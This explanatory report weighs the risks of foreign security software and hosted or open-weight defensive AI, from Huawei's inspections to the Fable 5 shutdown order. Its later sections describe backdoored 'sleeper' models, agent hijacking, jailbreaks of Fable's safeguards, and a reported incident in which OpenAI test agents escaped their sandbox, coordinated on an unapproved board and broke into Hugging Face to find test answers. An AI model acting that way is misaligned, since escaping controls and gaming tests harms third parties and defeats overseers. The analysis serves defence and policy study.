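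The centre's hardest task was to establish that it was reading the right code. Inspectors read the source code that programmers write, but operators install a binary, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source. If the inspectors can compile the source themselves and get an equivalent binary, they know that the two match. The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that Huawei's head office had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought.

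In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board still concluded that the arrangements had "sufficiently mitigated" any risks to national security. A year later it reported the missing code, and also that Huawei could not get a consistent result when it compiled the same product repeatedly. Huawei then sent the full code, and every new package contained more than the one it replaced. In its *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board told the government that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks had been dealt with. By then Huawei could reliably rebuild one product, but a year later no operator had been able to install that version, because it depended on other software that British networks lacked.

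The board was harsher in its *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The centre had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred flaws and other problems to operators. One release of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies, but it still included code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Huawei required programmers to use "safe" functions for copying data in memory, which check that the data fits. The inspectors found functions with safe names that simply called the unsafe ones, and the board suspected that some developers were hiding bad code instead of fixing it. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board had seen no detailed plan.

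In 2019 the centre matched source code to binaries for eight product builds. This was real progress, although Huawei did it as a special project for Britain, not as a routine result of its own process. Huawei was also supplying four operators with five versions of its 5G base station software, each of which the centre had to analyse. When Huawei repaired critical flaws in its broadband equipment, it added a command that switched off other protections. The board kept its verdict of limited assurance. For 2020 it reported that Huawei had made good progress on specific faults but "no overall improvement" in its engineering quality. The board dropped the phrase "limited assurance" and said the NCSC expected to offer better assurance once a new telecoms security law was in force.

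The government then stopped publishing the reports. Nadine Dorries made that decision as culture secretary, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, which cites the *Telegraph*. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* notes that the centre was still operating, but that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports.

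### What the British inspectors concluded about China

The NCSC told the board in 2019, and again in 2020, that it blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe they resulted from Chinese state interference. Huawei quoted this judgement in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019). It was fair to do so, because few people outside the company knew its code better than these inspectors.

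The judgement covers only the defects that the inspectors found. It also offers limited reassurance, because anyone who learns of an accidental flaw, including Chinese intelligence, can exploit it. An intelligence service with access to code this untidy would have little need to plant a flaw, and a planted flaw would look like the accidental ones. Huawei also had a fair complaint, because Britain had no such centre for Ericsson or Nokia, and nobody could tell from these reports whether their code was any better.

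Inspection still helped Britain. The NCSC knew the equipment well enough to tell Huawei how to repair it, and operators learned of flaws in time to protect themselves. In 2019 the centre found a nationally significant flaw and withheld the full details from Huawei until British operators had been able to respond, which would have been impossible if Britain had relied on Huawei's own announcements.

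But the arrangement depended on conditions that neither Britain nor Huawei controlled. American sanctions made it harder for the centre to buy testing tools, and in November 2020 Huawei had to transfer the centre to a separate company to keep it running. The British government also gave the effect of these sanctions, not the discovery of a backdoor, as its official reason for removing Huawei from 5G networks.

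### Ken Thompson's compiler

Even a perfect match between source and binary does not rule out a backdoor. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how an attacker could hide one that does not appear in any source code.

The attacker changes a compiler's source so that whenever the compiler translates the login program, it adds a second password that the attacker knows. The login program's source looks normal, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the trick. The attacker therefore makes another change, so that whenever the compiler translates a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source. The compiler's source is then clean too, but the installed compiler still adds the second password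 to every login program it produces and both changes to every new compiler.

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code. There is little public evidence that anyone has used the full self-copying attack he described against a supplier's customers, but simpler attacks on the tools that compile source code are well documented. The SolarWinds intruders swapped a file during compilation. In 2015 many Chinese developers downloaded an altered copy of Apple's programming tools, later named XcodeGhost, which added malicious code to their iPhone apps without changing the source. Huawei's tools would have been difficult to vouch for, because the oversight board found in 2019 that many were well out of support, that some could produce different results from the same source, and that the virtual machines used for compiling were full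 of leftovers from earlier work.

### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds are a partial answer. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. Developers have to remove accidental differences, such as the date and time that many compilers write into a file. Debian, a free operating system run by volunteers, has done this for most of its packages. Several organisations can then compile the source separately and compare their results with the copy the supplier distributes. If SolarWinds' customers had been able to do this, their results would not have matched the backdoored version of Orion.

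If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, their binaries will match and all contain the backdoor. David Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a test for this. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler is clean and its output does not vary, the final binary should be identical to the original compiler's binary. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to escape detection.

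Neither technique shows whether the source is safe. The oversight board wrote in 2019 that a proven link between source and binary is not evidence of quality or security. A hostile programmer can put the harmful part in the source, where it may look like ordinary code. In December 2015 the American firm Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers traced part of the change to 2012 and found that it depended on replacing a single constant used to generate random numbers. This could let whoever chose the new value decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper's own staff, with full access to the code, had missed the change for about three years. No one can yet read the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make it up, as inspectors can read source code.

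Security software can also change much faster than inspectors review it. The NCSC wanted the Banbury centre to examine each relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. An antivirus product that updates its detection rules only once a day would do so about 730 times between two examinations. A supplier could also send a malicious rule to a single customer, and inspectors elsewhere would never receive it. Reviewing a program also cannot show what the supplier does with uploaded files on its own servers.

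### Kaspersky's transparency programme

Kaspersky announced its Global Transparency Initiative in October 2017, a month after the American government ordered its software off federal computers. It opened a review centre in Zurich in November 2018 and later added others in cities including Madrid, São Paulo and Singapore. The company says officials and business customers can read its source code and detection rules there, and compile a product to compare with the released version. Most of its competitors have not gone this far. Kaspersky also hired one of the four largest accounting firms to audit how it develops and releases detection rules, and offered up to $100,000 to outsiders who report serious flaws.

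Kaspersky also began moving the suspicious files and telemetry that its products collect from European users to data centres in Zurich, and later did the same for users in other regions. The US Bureau of Industry and Security accepted in its determination against the company that threat data from North America was stored and processed on Swiss servers.

Putting Kaspersky's servers in Zurich makes it harder for Russia to seize them, but anyone with the right password can read them from Moscow. Unless an outside party controls the accounts, only the company's own policies limit what its staff in Russia can see. Audits can show whether a company followed its procedures over some past period, but not how it would respond to a secret order. Kaspersky said in 2018 that it would also compile its products and detection rules in Switzerland under independent supervision. That would make tampering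 at that stage harder, but engineers in Russia would still write the code.

The programme is a better response to the charge of secrecy than to the charge that Russia could compel the company. Kaspersky can reasonably say that it opened its code and that no visitor has reported a backdoor. But the German warning of 2022 and the American ban of 2024 were both based on what might happen later, which a clean review does not address.

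### The offers that the Commerce Department refused

In January 2024 Kaspersky offered the Commerce Department several measures in place of a ban. The published determination describes them only in general terms, with the details in a confidential appendix. Kaspersky said publicly that it had proposed letting a trusted third party verify its products. In July 2024 it set out a similar framework. Threat data would stay in the customer's region, out of reach of staff in Russia, and an independent reviewer would check the incoming data and every update.

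The department rejected Kaspersky's offers on all three of its grounds. Kaspersky had proposed changes to its American operations and staff to address Russian jurisdiction, but the department said that the American business would still be tied to the foreign one and that employees in Russia could still reach its systems. It found none of the measures "completely effective" at protecting sensitive data, partly because engineers outside the United States could still write flaws into the code. On sabotage, it said the measures did not address the risk of Kaspersky deliberately withholding new detection rules, or the many ways it could misuse its kernel access.

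Some of these objections had technical answers. Kaspersky already sold a version of its cloud service, the Kaspersky Private Security Network, that large customers could run inside their own networks without sending data out. A customer that also blocked the software's other outgoing connections would have removed most of the surveillance risk, whatever the code contained, though few households could do this. A reviewer could have caught a delay aimed at the United States by comparing the rules sent to Americans with those sent to everyone else, but could not have noticed a rule that Kaspersky had decided not to write for anyone.

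No technical measure could have met the jurisdiction objection. Meeting it would have required an American company to buy the code and hire its own engineers and researchers. But much of the product's quality came from Kaspersky's researchers and its data from hundreds of millions of users, and keeping access to them would have kept the ties to Russia that the department objected to. Even a complete break might not have been enough, since the US government later excluded Acronis from federal systems after the company had left Russia.

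The department was in effect asking for certainty, which no supplier can provide, including an American one. That standard was defensible for antivirus software, which is easy to replace, but it would be much harder to defend for a product with no good substitute.

### Foreign software under a domestic operator

A "sovereign cloud" is meant to keep a foreign product in use without the foreign company running it day to day. The supplier licenses its software to a domestic firm, which controls the computers, employs the administrators and decides what may connect. The supplier sends new versions but cannot log in. Cloud companies also use the term more loosely. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud keeps data and staff in the European Union, but it is still owned by Amazon, which is subject to American law.

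The French company S3NS follows the stricter model. The defence and electronics group Thales, its majority owner, created it with Google in 2022 to run Google's cloud software in French data centres, separately from Google's own network. In December 2025 the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gave the service its SecNumCloud qualification, which French policy requires for the state's most sensitive data held in commercial clouds. To qualify, a provider must be based in the EU, and no single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24 percent of it. S3NS says it quarantines and checks Google's updates before installing them.

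This removes most of the risk of surveillance by the supplier. Google does not hold the customers' data, so it should have nothing in its "possession, custody, or control" to hand over under an American warrant, although no court is known to have tested that. Hidden code could still try to send data out, but the data would have to pass through a network that S3NS controls and can monitor.

Sabotage remains possible. S3NS can test an update and refuse it, which should catch a crude attack or an honest mistake, but it cannot study every change in a product as large as Google's cloud. The Banbury inspectors struggled with just a handful of base stations. A flaw designed to lie idle until a certain date would probably go undetected.

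Local hosting slows the effects of a withdrawal but does not remove the threat. Google cannot simply close a French ministry's account, because S3NS manages the accounts. But if Washington forbade Google to supply S3NS, S3NS would stop receiving security fixes. The service would keep running while attackers discovered flaws that Google had repaired elsewhere, and S3NS would have to patch millions of lines of code it did not write or move its customers to another system.

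Local operation would be a weaker safeguard for a security product than for a cloud service. After six months without updates, a cloud service still stores files and runs programs, though with growing risk, but a security product without new detection rules misses the newest attacks, which are often the ones that matter most. The product's quality also depends on data from customers in many countries. A state that kept all its telemetry at home would make the foreign supplier's rules worse for everyone, including itself, and a state that quarantined each new rule for a day would be without its protection for that day.

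## What a defensive AI system would need to see and do

Defensive AI means models or agents that find and fix software flaws, or that detect and respond to attacks. An agent is a model that can run commands and use other programs as well as write text. The strongest models are hosted on the provider's computers, mostly in the United States. The customer sends text and gets text back, so any information the model needs must leave the customer's network. How sensitive that information is depends on the task. An American model can check a public software library without access to any state's secrets, but a model that defends a power company's network may need the same passwords as the company's administrators.

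### From public code to live systems

Hospitals and ministries run a lot of open-source software, such as OpenSSL, the encryption library that British inspectors found in Huawei's software. Anyone can read this code, so a model can scan it without confidential data leaving the country, and the provider needs no government's permission. The provider does learn about flaws first, which gives it a head start on everyone who uses the library. It can alter only the fix it proposes, which the project's maintainers can refuse, but their review can fail. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a small compression tool, and then hid a backdoor in it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in March 2024 only because logins on a machine he was testing had become about half a second slower.

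A utility's private code is more sensitive. To scan the program that schedules a waterworks' pumps, a model has to read its source code, which often contains programmers' notes, internal network addresses and sometimes passwords left in by mistake. All of this goes to the provider, which learns how the system works and where it is weak. The utility's programmers have to approve the fixes, but few will check every line, since they use the model largely because they lack time. The provider could also do harm by withholding a flaw the model had found. If the model reported forty flaws and omitted one more, the utility would take the omission for an ordinary miss. The Commerce Department similarly feared that Kaspersky could withhold detection rules from chosen customers.

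A system that watches for intruders needs a continuous supply of logs and network traffic. These records show who logs in, when and from where, and which machines connect to each other, and they may include the text of emails. The provider therefore learns an organisation's daily routine and what its defenders have noticed. A foreign ministry that used an American model to look for spies would be telling an American company, almost immediately, whether it had detected an American operation.

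A system that only reads cannot change the network, but it influences the people who act on its alerts, and outsiders can influence it through what it reads. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that put instructions into the emails, websites or code an agent reads, so that it abandons its task and, for example, sends out its user's data. A defensive agent is more exposed to this than most because the logs and traffic it reads contain a lot of text written by attackers.

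An agent that makes changes itself needs the deepest access. It logs in with an administrator's account, cuts connections, resets passwords, installs patches and takes machines off the network. The argument for allowing this is speed. In *Switzerland's Open AI Model Could Help Guard The Web*, Ibrahim interviews Andrei Kucharavy, a Swiss professor, who says the most advanced AI systems can perform thousands of actions a minute, which no human team can match.

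With a hosted model, everything such an agent reads goes to the provider, and every command comes back from the provider's computers. In effect, the provider has a permanent remote login that can alter whatever the agent's account can alter, which on many networks is nearly everything. An AI agent writes new commands for each situation, so unlike an antivirus product, it has no file of rules to inspect beforehand. The provider could also change the agent's behaviour for a single customer by adding a few lines of instructions on its own servers, leaving the customer no update to examine.

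### The list of unpatched flaws

The most sensitive thing a defensive AI produces is a list of unfixed flaws in a state's own systems. The Commerce Department reasonably worried that Russian hackers could use what Kaspersky knew about flaws on its customers' devices, but the hackers would still have had to match a flaw to a device and write the attack. An AI scan leaves attackers much less to do. It identifies the faulty line, explains how an attacker could reach it, and may include a working demonstration, because engineers want proof before they change a running system. If the code is private, nobody else is likely to know of the flaw, so no software company will issue a fix and no antivirus rule will look for attacks on it.

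The scanner's list of security flaws stays useful to an attacker until engineers have fixed them. Power stations and waterworks often install changes only during planned shutdowns, which can be many months apart. A faster scanner may make the state more vulnerable at first, because it adds flaws to the list faster than engineers can fix them.

Governments want this kind of information. US officials use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used one flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools. In 2017 other hackers used the same flaw to spread WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya. China requires companies to report flaws in their products to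 a government ministry.

Nobody has published evidence that a government obtained a customer's list of flaws from an AI company. But the company has the list, at least while the model is writing it. Section 702 seems to apply at least as clearly to a company that hosts a model for a foreign ministry as to an antivirus company. Even an honest provider that no government had approached would be an attractive target for hackers, since it might hold such lists for customers in many countries.

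### Thirty days on the provider's servers

How long the provider keeps this material depends on its terms. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners only. Some business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic did not store what they sent, but it stopped offering this for the new models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic would keep every prompt and answer for 30 days, including when customers reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

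Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, and a spying campaign may look harmless one message at a time. The company said that by default none of its staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could do so when, for example, an automated system flagged something, and a log they could not alter would record each access. The company would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

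These are serious protections against a curious employee, but they help less with the risks in this case. A utility that had a model scan its programs for a month would leave a month's worth of its source code and its flaws on the servers of the provider or an American cloud company. Anthropic's safety systems are also meant to detect people looking for ways to break into software, so they are probably more likely to flag defensive security work than ordinary office work. Flagged data can be kept longer and read by people. The exception for legal requirements covers orders from the company's home government.

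Customers objected to the policy, and in September Anthropic gave way on part of it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that, after talks with more than 100 businesses, the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. OpenAI had announced something similar the month before. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which as of November 2026 lists models up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still gives a default retention period of at least 30 days. While the new system is being introduced, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business, but Anthropic may change or withdraw this option. The description of this option does not mention the Mythos models, which are available only to partners Anthropic has approved.

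For a foreign government, customer-controlled storage solves only part of the problem. Willing names storage services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all subject to American law. She points out that a promise not to keep prompts may not cover metadata and other records. Even a provider that stores nothing has to process the text to answer it. Zero retention limits what someone could later obtain through a court order or a break-in, but a provider under a new order could start keeping the data the next day. Commerce rejected Kaspersky's limits on staff access for much the same reason. Anthropic changed its retention terms twice in three months, though it did so openly and one of the changes favoured its customers.

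### Running the model at home

A state can avoid this problem by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights have been published, and running it on its own computers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, did this in July 2026 to investigate an attack on its own systems after hosted models refused to help. "None of your sensitive data leaves your infrastructure," one of its engineers, Lewis Tunstall, told Ibrahim. The developer also cannot withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

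The drawback is weaker protection. Kucharavy, who leads security for Apertus, an open model developed in Switzerland, says the model can find flaws, suggest patches and reconstruct an attack from logs, but still has considerable limitations. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI, the American government's AI testing institute, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly with CAISI's British counterpart, reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, did "significantly" worse on cyber tests than the newest leading models. Defenders who rely on these models may face attackers using more capable ones.

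A state that wants both privacy and reasonable quality is therefore likely to use a model trained in China. The state's data stays in the country, but a Chinese company decided what the model learned, so the state needs some way to check the model.

### Why code review does not work on weights

As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them. Someone can hide malware in the code or in the files that come with the weights, and inspectors can look for it with ordinary security tools. The weights, however, are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. The training process adjusted them until the model gave good answers. British inspectors could compile Huawei's source code and compare the result with the installed product, but weights have no source code to compile. The closest equivalent is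 the training data and the record of the training process, which companies rarely publish in full, and repeating the training of a leading model would cost more than most states would spend on a check.

Hartford argues in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that open weights run locally are more auditable than any cloud service. He is largely right about surveillance, since anyone can run DeepSeek's weights with a network monitor and see that they send nothing out. But monitoring the network does not show whether the model will write worse code for some customers or ignore a certain intruder. An agent built on the same weights can also send data out if its owner has given it internet access.

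### Hidden triggers

A "backdoor" in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In the best-known demonstration, from January 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave the year as 2024. A company that had tested this model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong with it. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

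In theory, a supplier could hide a trigger much better than that. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide on loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing a few minor details. The classifier looks normal to everyone else.

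The paper has two main results. The first covers any classifier that the user can test only by sending it inputs and looking at the answers. The supplier can plant a backdoor such that no practical amount of testing would find an input on which the altered model differs from the unaltered one. The second covers some simple types of model, and it holds even when the user has the weights and the training data. The supplier can plant a backdoor that the user cannot detect while following the agreed training method and tampering only with the random numbers it starts from. Both results depend on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve.

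The second result covers small, simple networks, and Goldwasser and her co-authors present it as a proof of concept. They do not show that anyone can do this to a modern language model while it trains. Their conclusion that users of a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk is still fair, because most governments that use a hosted model are in the position their first result describes, where they can only ask the model questions and read its answers.

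Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter a model only through labelled examples in its training data, as most of those in language-model research do. He proves that the trigger for such a backdoor can't be both easy for the attacker to plant and impossible for the defender to reconstruct. If the attacker's examples are enough to teach the model the trigger, a defender with as many examples can repeat the training and learn it too. In his experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, every backdoor that worked could be recovered, as the theory predicts.

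The proof assumes the defender has the weights and a representative set of inputs on which the trigger does and does not work. Kaneko acknowledges an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain. A state worried about a trigger meant for wartime would have no such examples. The proof also does not cover attackers who use other channels, such as the random numbers in Goldwasser's paper or direct changes to the weights. An outsider who slips bad examples into a company's training data is limited to the channel Kaneko studied, but the company itself can use the others. His result is therefore more useful to an American or Chinese company worried about intruders than to a state worried about that company.

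Practical detection has improved but remains patchy. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing what they are. It relies on two weaknesses in the backdoors researchers have planted so far. The altered models tend to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, and an approximate version of the trigger often works. The scanner found 36 of 41 models altered to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such threats. It also recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models altered to write insecure code when triggered, a behaviour that matters more for a defensive tool.

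These tests used models of up to 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Researchers had also altered the test models themselves and did not try to evade the scanner, whereas an intelligence service would. The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot check a hosted model.

Other methods help partially. In a copy of the Anthropic experiment, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases close to the real trigger first. None of these phrases set off the hidden behaviour, but they would have given an auditor a good idea of where to look. Researchers have also had success monitoring a model's internal signals to detect when it is about to misbehave, which does not require knowing the trigger. This too works only for someone who controls the computers on which the model runs.

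An article on the American law and policy site Just Security argues that backdoors, vulnerability to hijacking and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary are "all measurable", and that the government should set test standards for them. It adds that no Chinese model would come close to passing. Testers can measure vulnerability to hijacking and ideological alignment reasonably well, but the claim goes too far for backdoors, because a scan that finds none does not establish that a model has none.

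### What tests of Chinese models found

The US government has tested several Chinese models, and its findings are mostly about weaknesses and political slant. In September 2025 CAISI, part of the same Commerce Department that banned Kaspersky, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

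CAISI also asked the models 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the Israeli trade site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party claims as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 was 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese.

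The evaluation drew fair criticism. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did not present it neutrally, saying it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, who makes models without safeguards, calls it a political hit piece. He objects that it found no backdoors or data theft, that some benchmarks were private so nobody could repeat them, and that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. He also says it did not clearly distinguish DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, from weights that people run on their own machines. His complaint that CAISI left out other open models is only partly right, because one of the American models it tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight.

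For a state choosing a defensive tool that will read firewall logs, the hijacking result matters much more than the answers about Chinese history. The weakness has little to do with Beijing, since any criminal could exploit it. It may also be temporary. By July 2026, CAISI had found that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, appeared more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

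The political results do show how easily a tester can miss behaviour that depends on context. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A government that tested it only in Spanish would have found almost no agreement with the party's positions.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) comes closer to addressing the fear of sabotage. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, running the published weights directly so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. They added details that should have made no difference, such as who the code was for and where that customer was based. They sent each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these details, for a total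 of 30,250 prompts. Another language model judged how secure the code was, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, even when it had already worked out a detailed plan.

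Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most alarming results, noting that it gave a rate for one very specific case, the control system in Tibet, and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. The study's design gives his suspicion some weight. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each of 121 combinations, so a few will look bad by chance, and if it chose the worst one, 27.2 percent overstates the typical effect. CrowdStrike also competes with foreign suppliers for customers. But it reported statistically significant effects for several topics, all sensitive in Beijing, and chance would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

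CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's line taught it to associate the groups with bad things, and that this affected its programming. That seems more likely than deliberate sabotage, because an intelligence service would want a larger effect that was harder to find. The flawed code would still harm a Tibetan exile organisation that used the model to fix its software. A somewhat higher rate of flaws for one customer would also be very hard to spot in practice, because the model writes flawed code 19 percent of the time anyway.

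Further training by somebody else may remove such a slant. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model whose answers denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model derived from it whose answers acknowledged the evidence. But political censorship is easy to check for because testers know which questions to ask. A hidden trigger could survive further training, as one did in Anthropic's experiment.

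### Agents that exceed their instructions

A defensive agent can do serious damage even if its supplier is honest and no government has interfered. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing several of its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round these controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging Face's. A powerful internal-only model, running with reduced safeguards, did most of this. OpenAI described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

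Staff from METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. The agents were searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would help them do well on the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

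OpenAI's agents got into other companies' systems besides Hugging Face's, and OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs beforehand, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Ibrahim writes that the agents hacked dozens of corporate and government websites in all and that Australia's healthcare system was among the targets, but she does not say what they reached there. She adds that the incidents ended before they had serious consequences.

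These were tests of hacking ability under reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often a product sold to a hospital would misbehave. They are much stronger evidence that an agent can treat a security barrier as an obstacle to its task, and that the company running it may not notice in time. OpenAI's agents had to break into the systems they damaged, while a defensive agent would start with a valid password. If told to get an intruder out of a hospital's network no matter what, it might disconnect machines doctors were using.

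A domestic agent would carry this risk too, but the risk is harder for a recipient state to deal with when the agent is foreign, because the state would struggle to tell a mistake from sabotage disguised as one. The record of what the model read and why it chose each command could settle the question, but it would be largely on the provider's servers. METR's investigators could study the July attack because OpenAI let them into its offices, and OpenAI decided what to redact from their report. A ministry in another country would depend on the provider in the same way.

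## How access to a hosted AI defence can be cut off

An antivirus program that loses its supplier can keep running for a while on old rules, but a hosted model runs on the provider's computers and stops working when access to them is lost. Scans end partway and new alerts go unread. An agent that had begun isolating infected machines may leave some of them disconnected and the job unfinished.

A customer that loses access keeps what the model has already produced. Installed patches still work, as do detection rules the model wrote for the customer's own tools. The customer also has the model's reports of flaws, but a utility with many unfixed flaws may have been counting on the model to write the fixes. Losing access therefore does less harm to a state that has used the model to clean up old code than to one that has let it watch the network and answer attacks.

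The provider's home government can order it to stop the service, the provider can choose to stop it, or the provider's safety filters can block a particular request. By far the largest cut-off to date came from a US government order in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable's extra safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 went to approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

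On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

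Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any country or to any foreign national, wherever that person lived. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

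Lutnick seems to have intended this. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him the company could not keep the model out under such an order, Lutnick replied, "That's the point." *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a blog post by thezvi that is hostile to the order, quotes the exchange.

### Washington's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because attacks using it could threaten the global financial system.

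David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, made the fullest public case for the order. He said a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer product from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that a bypass letting someone operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. He also said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and had acted "reluctantly" when he refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Outsiders had already reached the restricted Mythos model in April, using information from a data breach. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.

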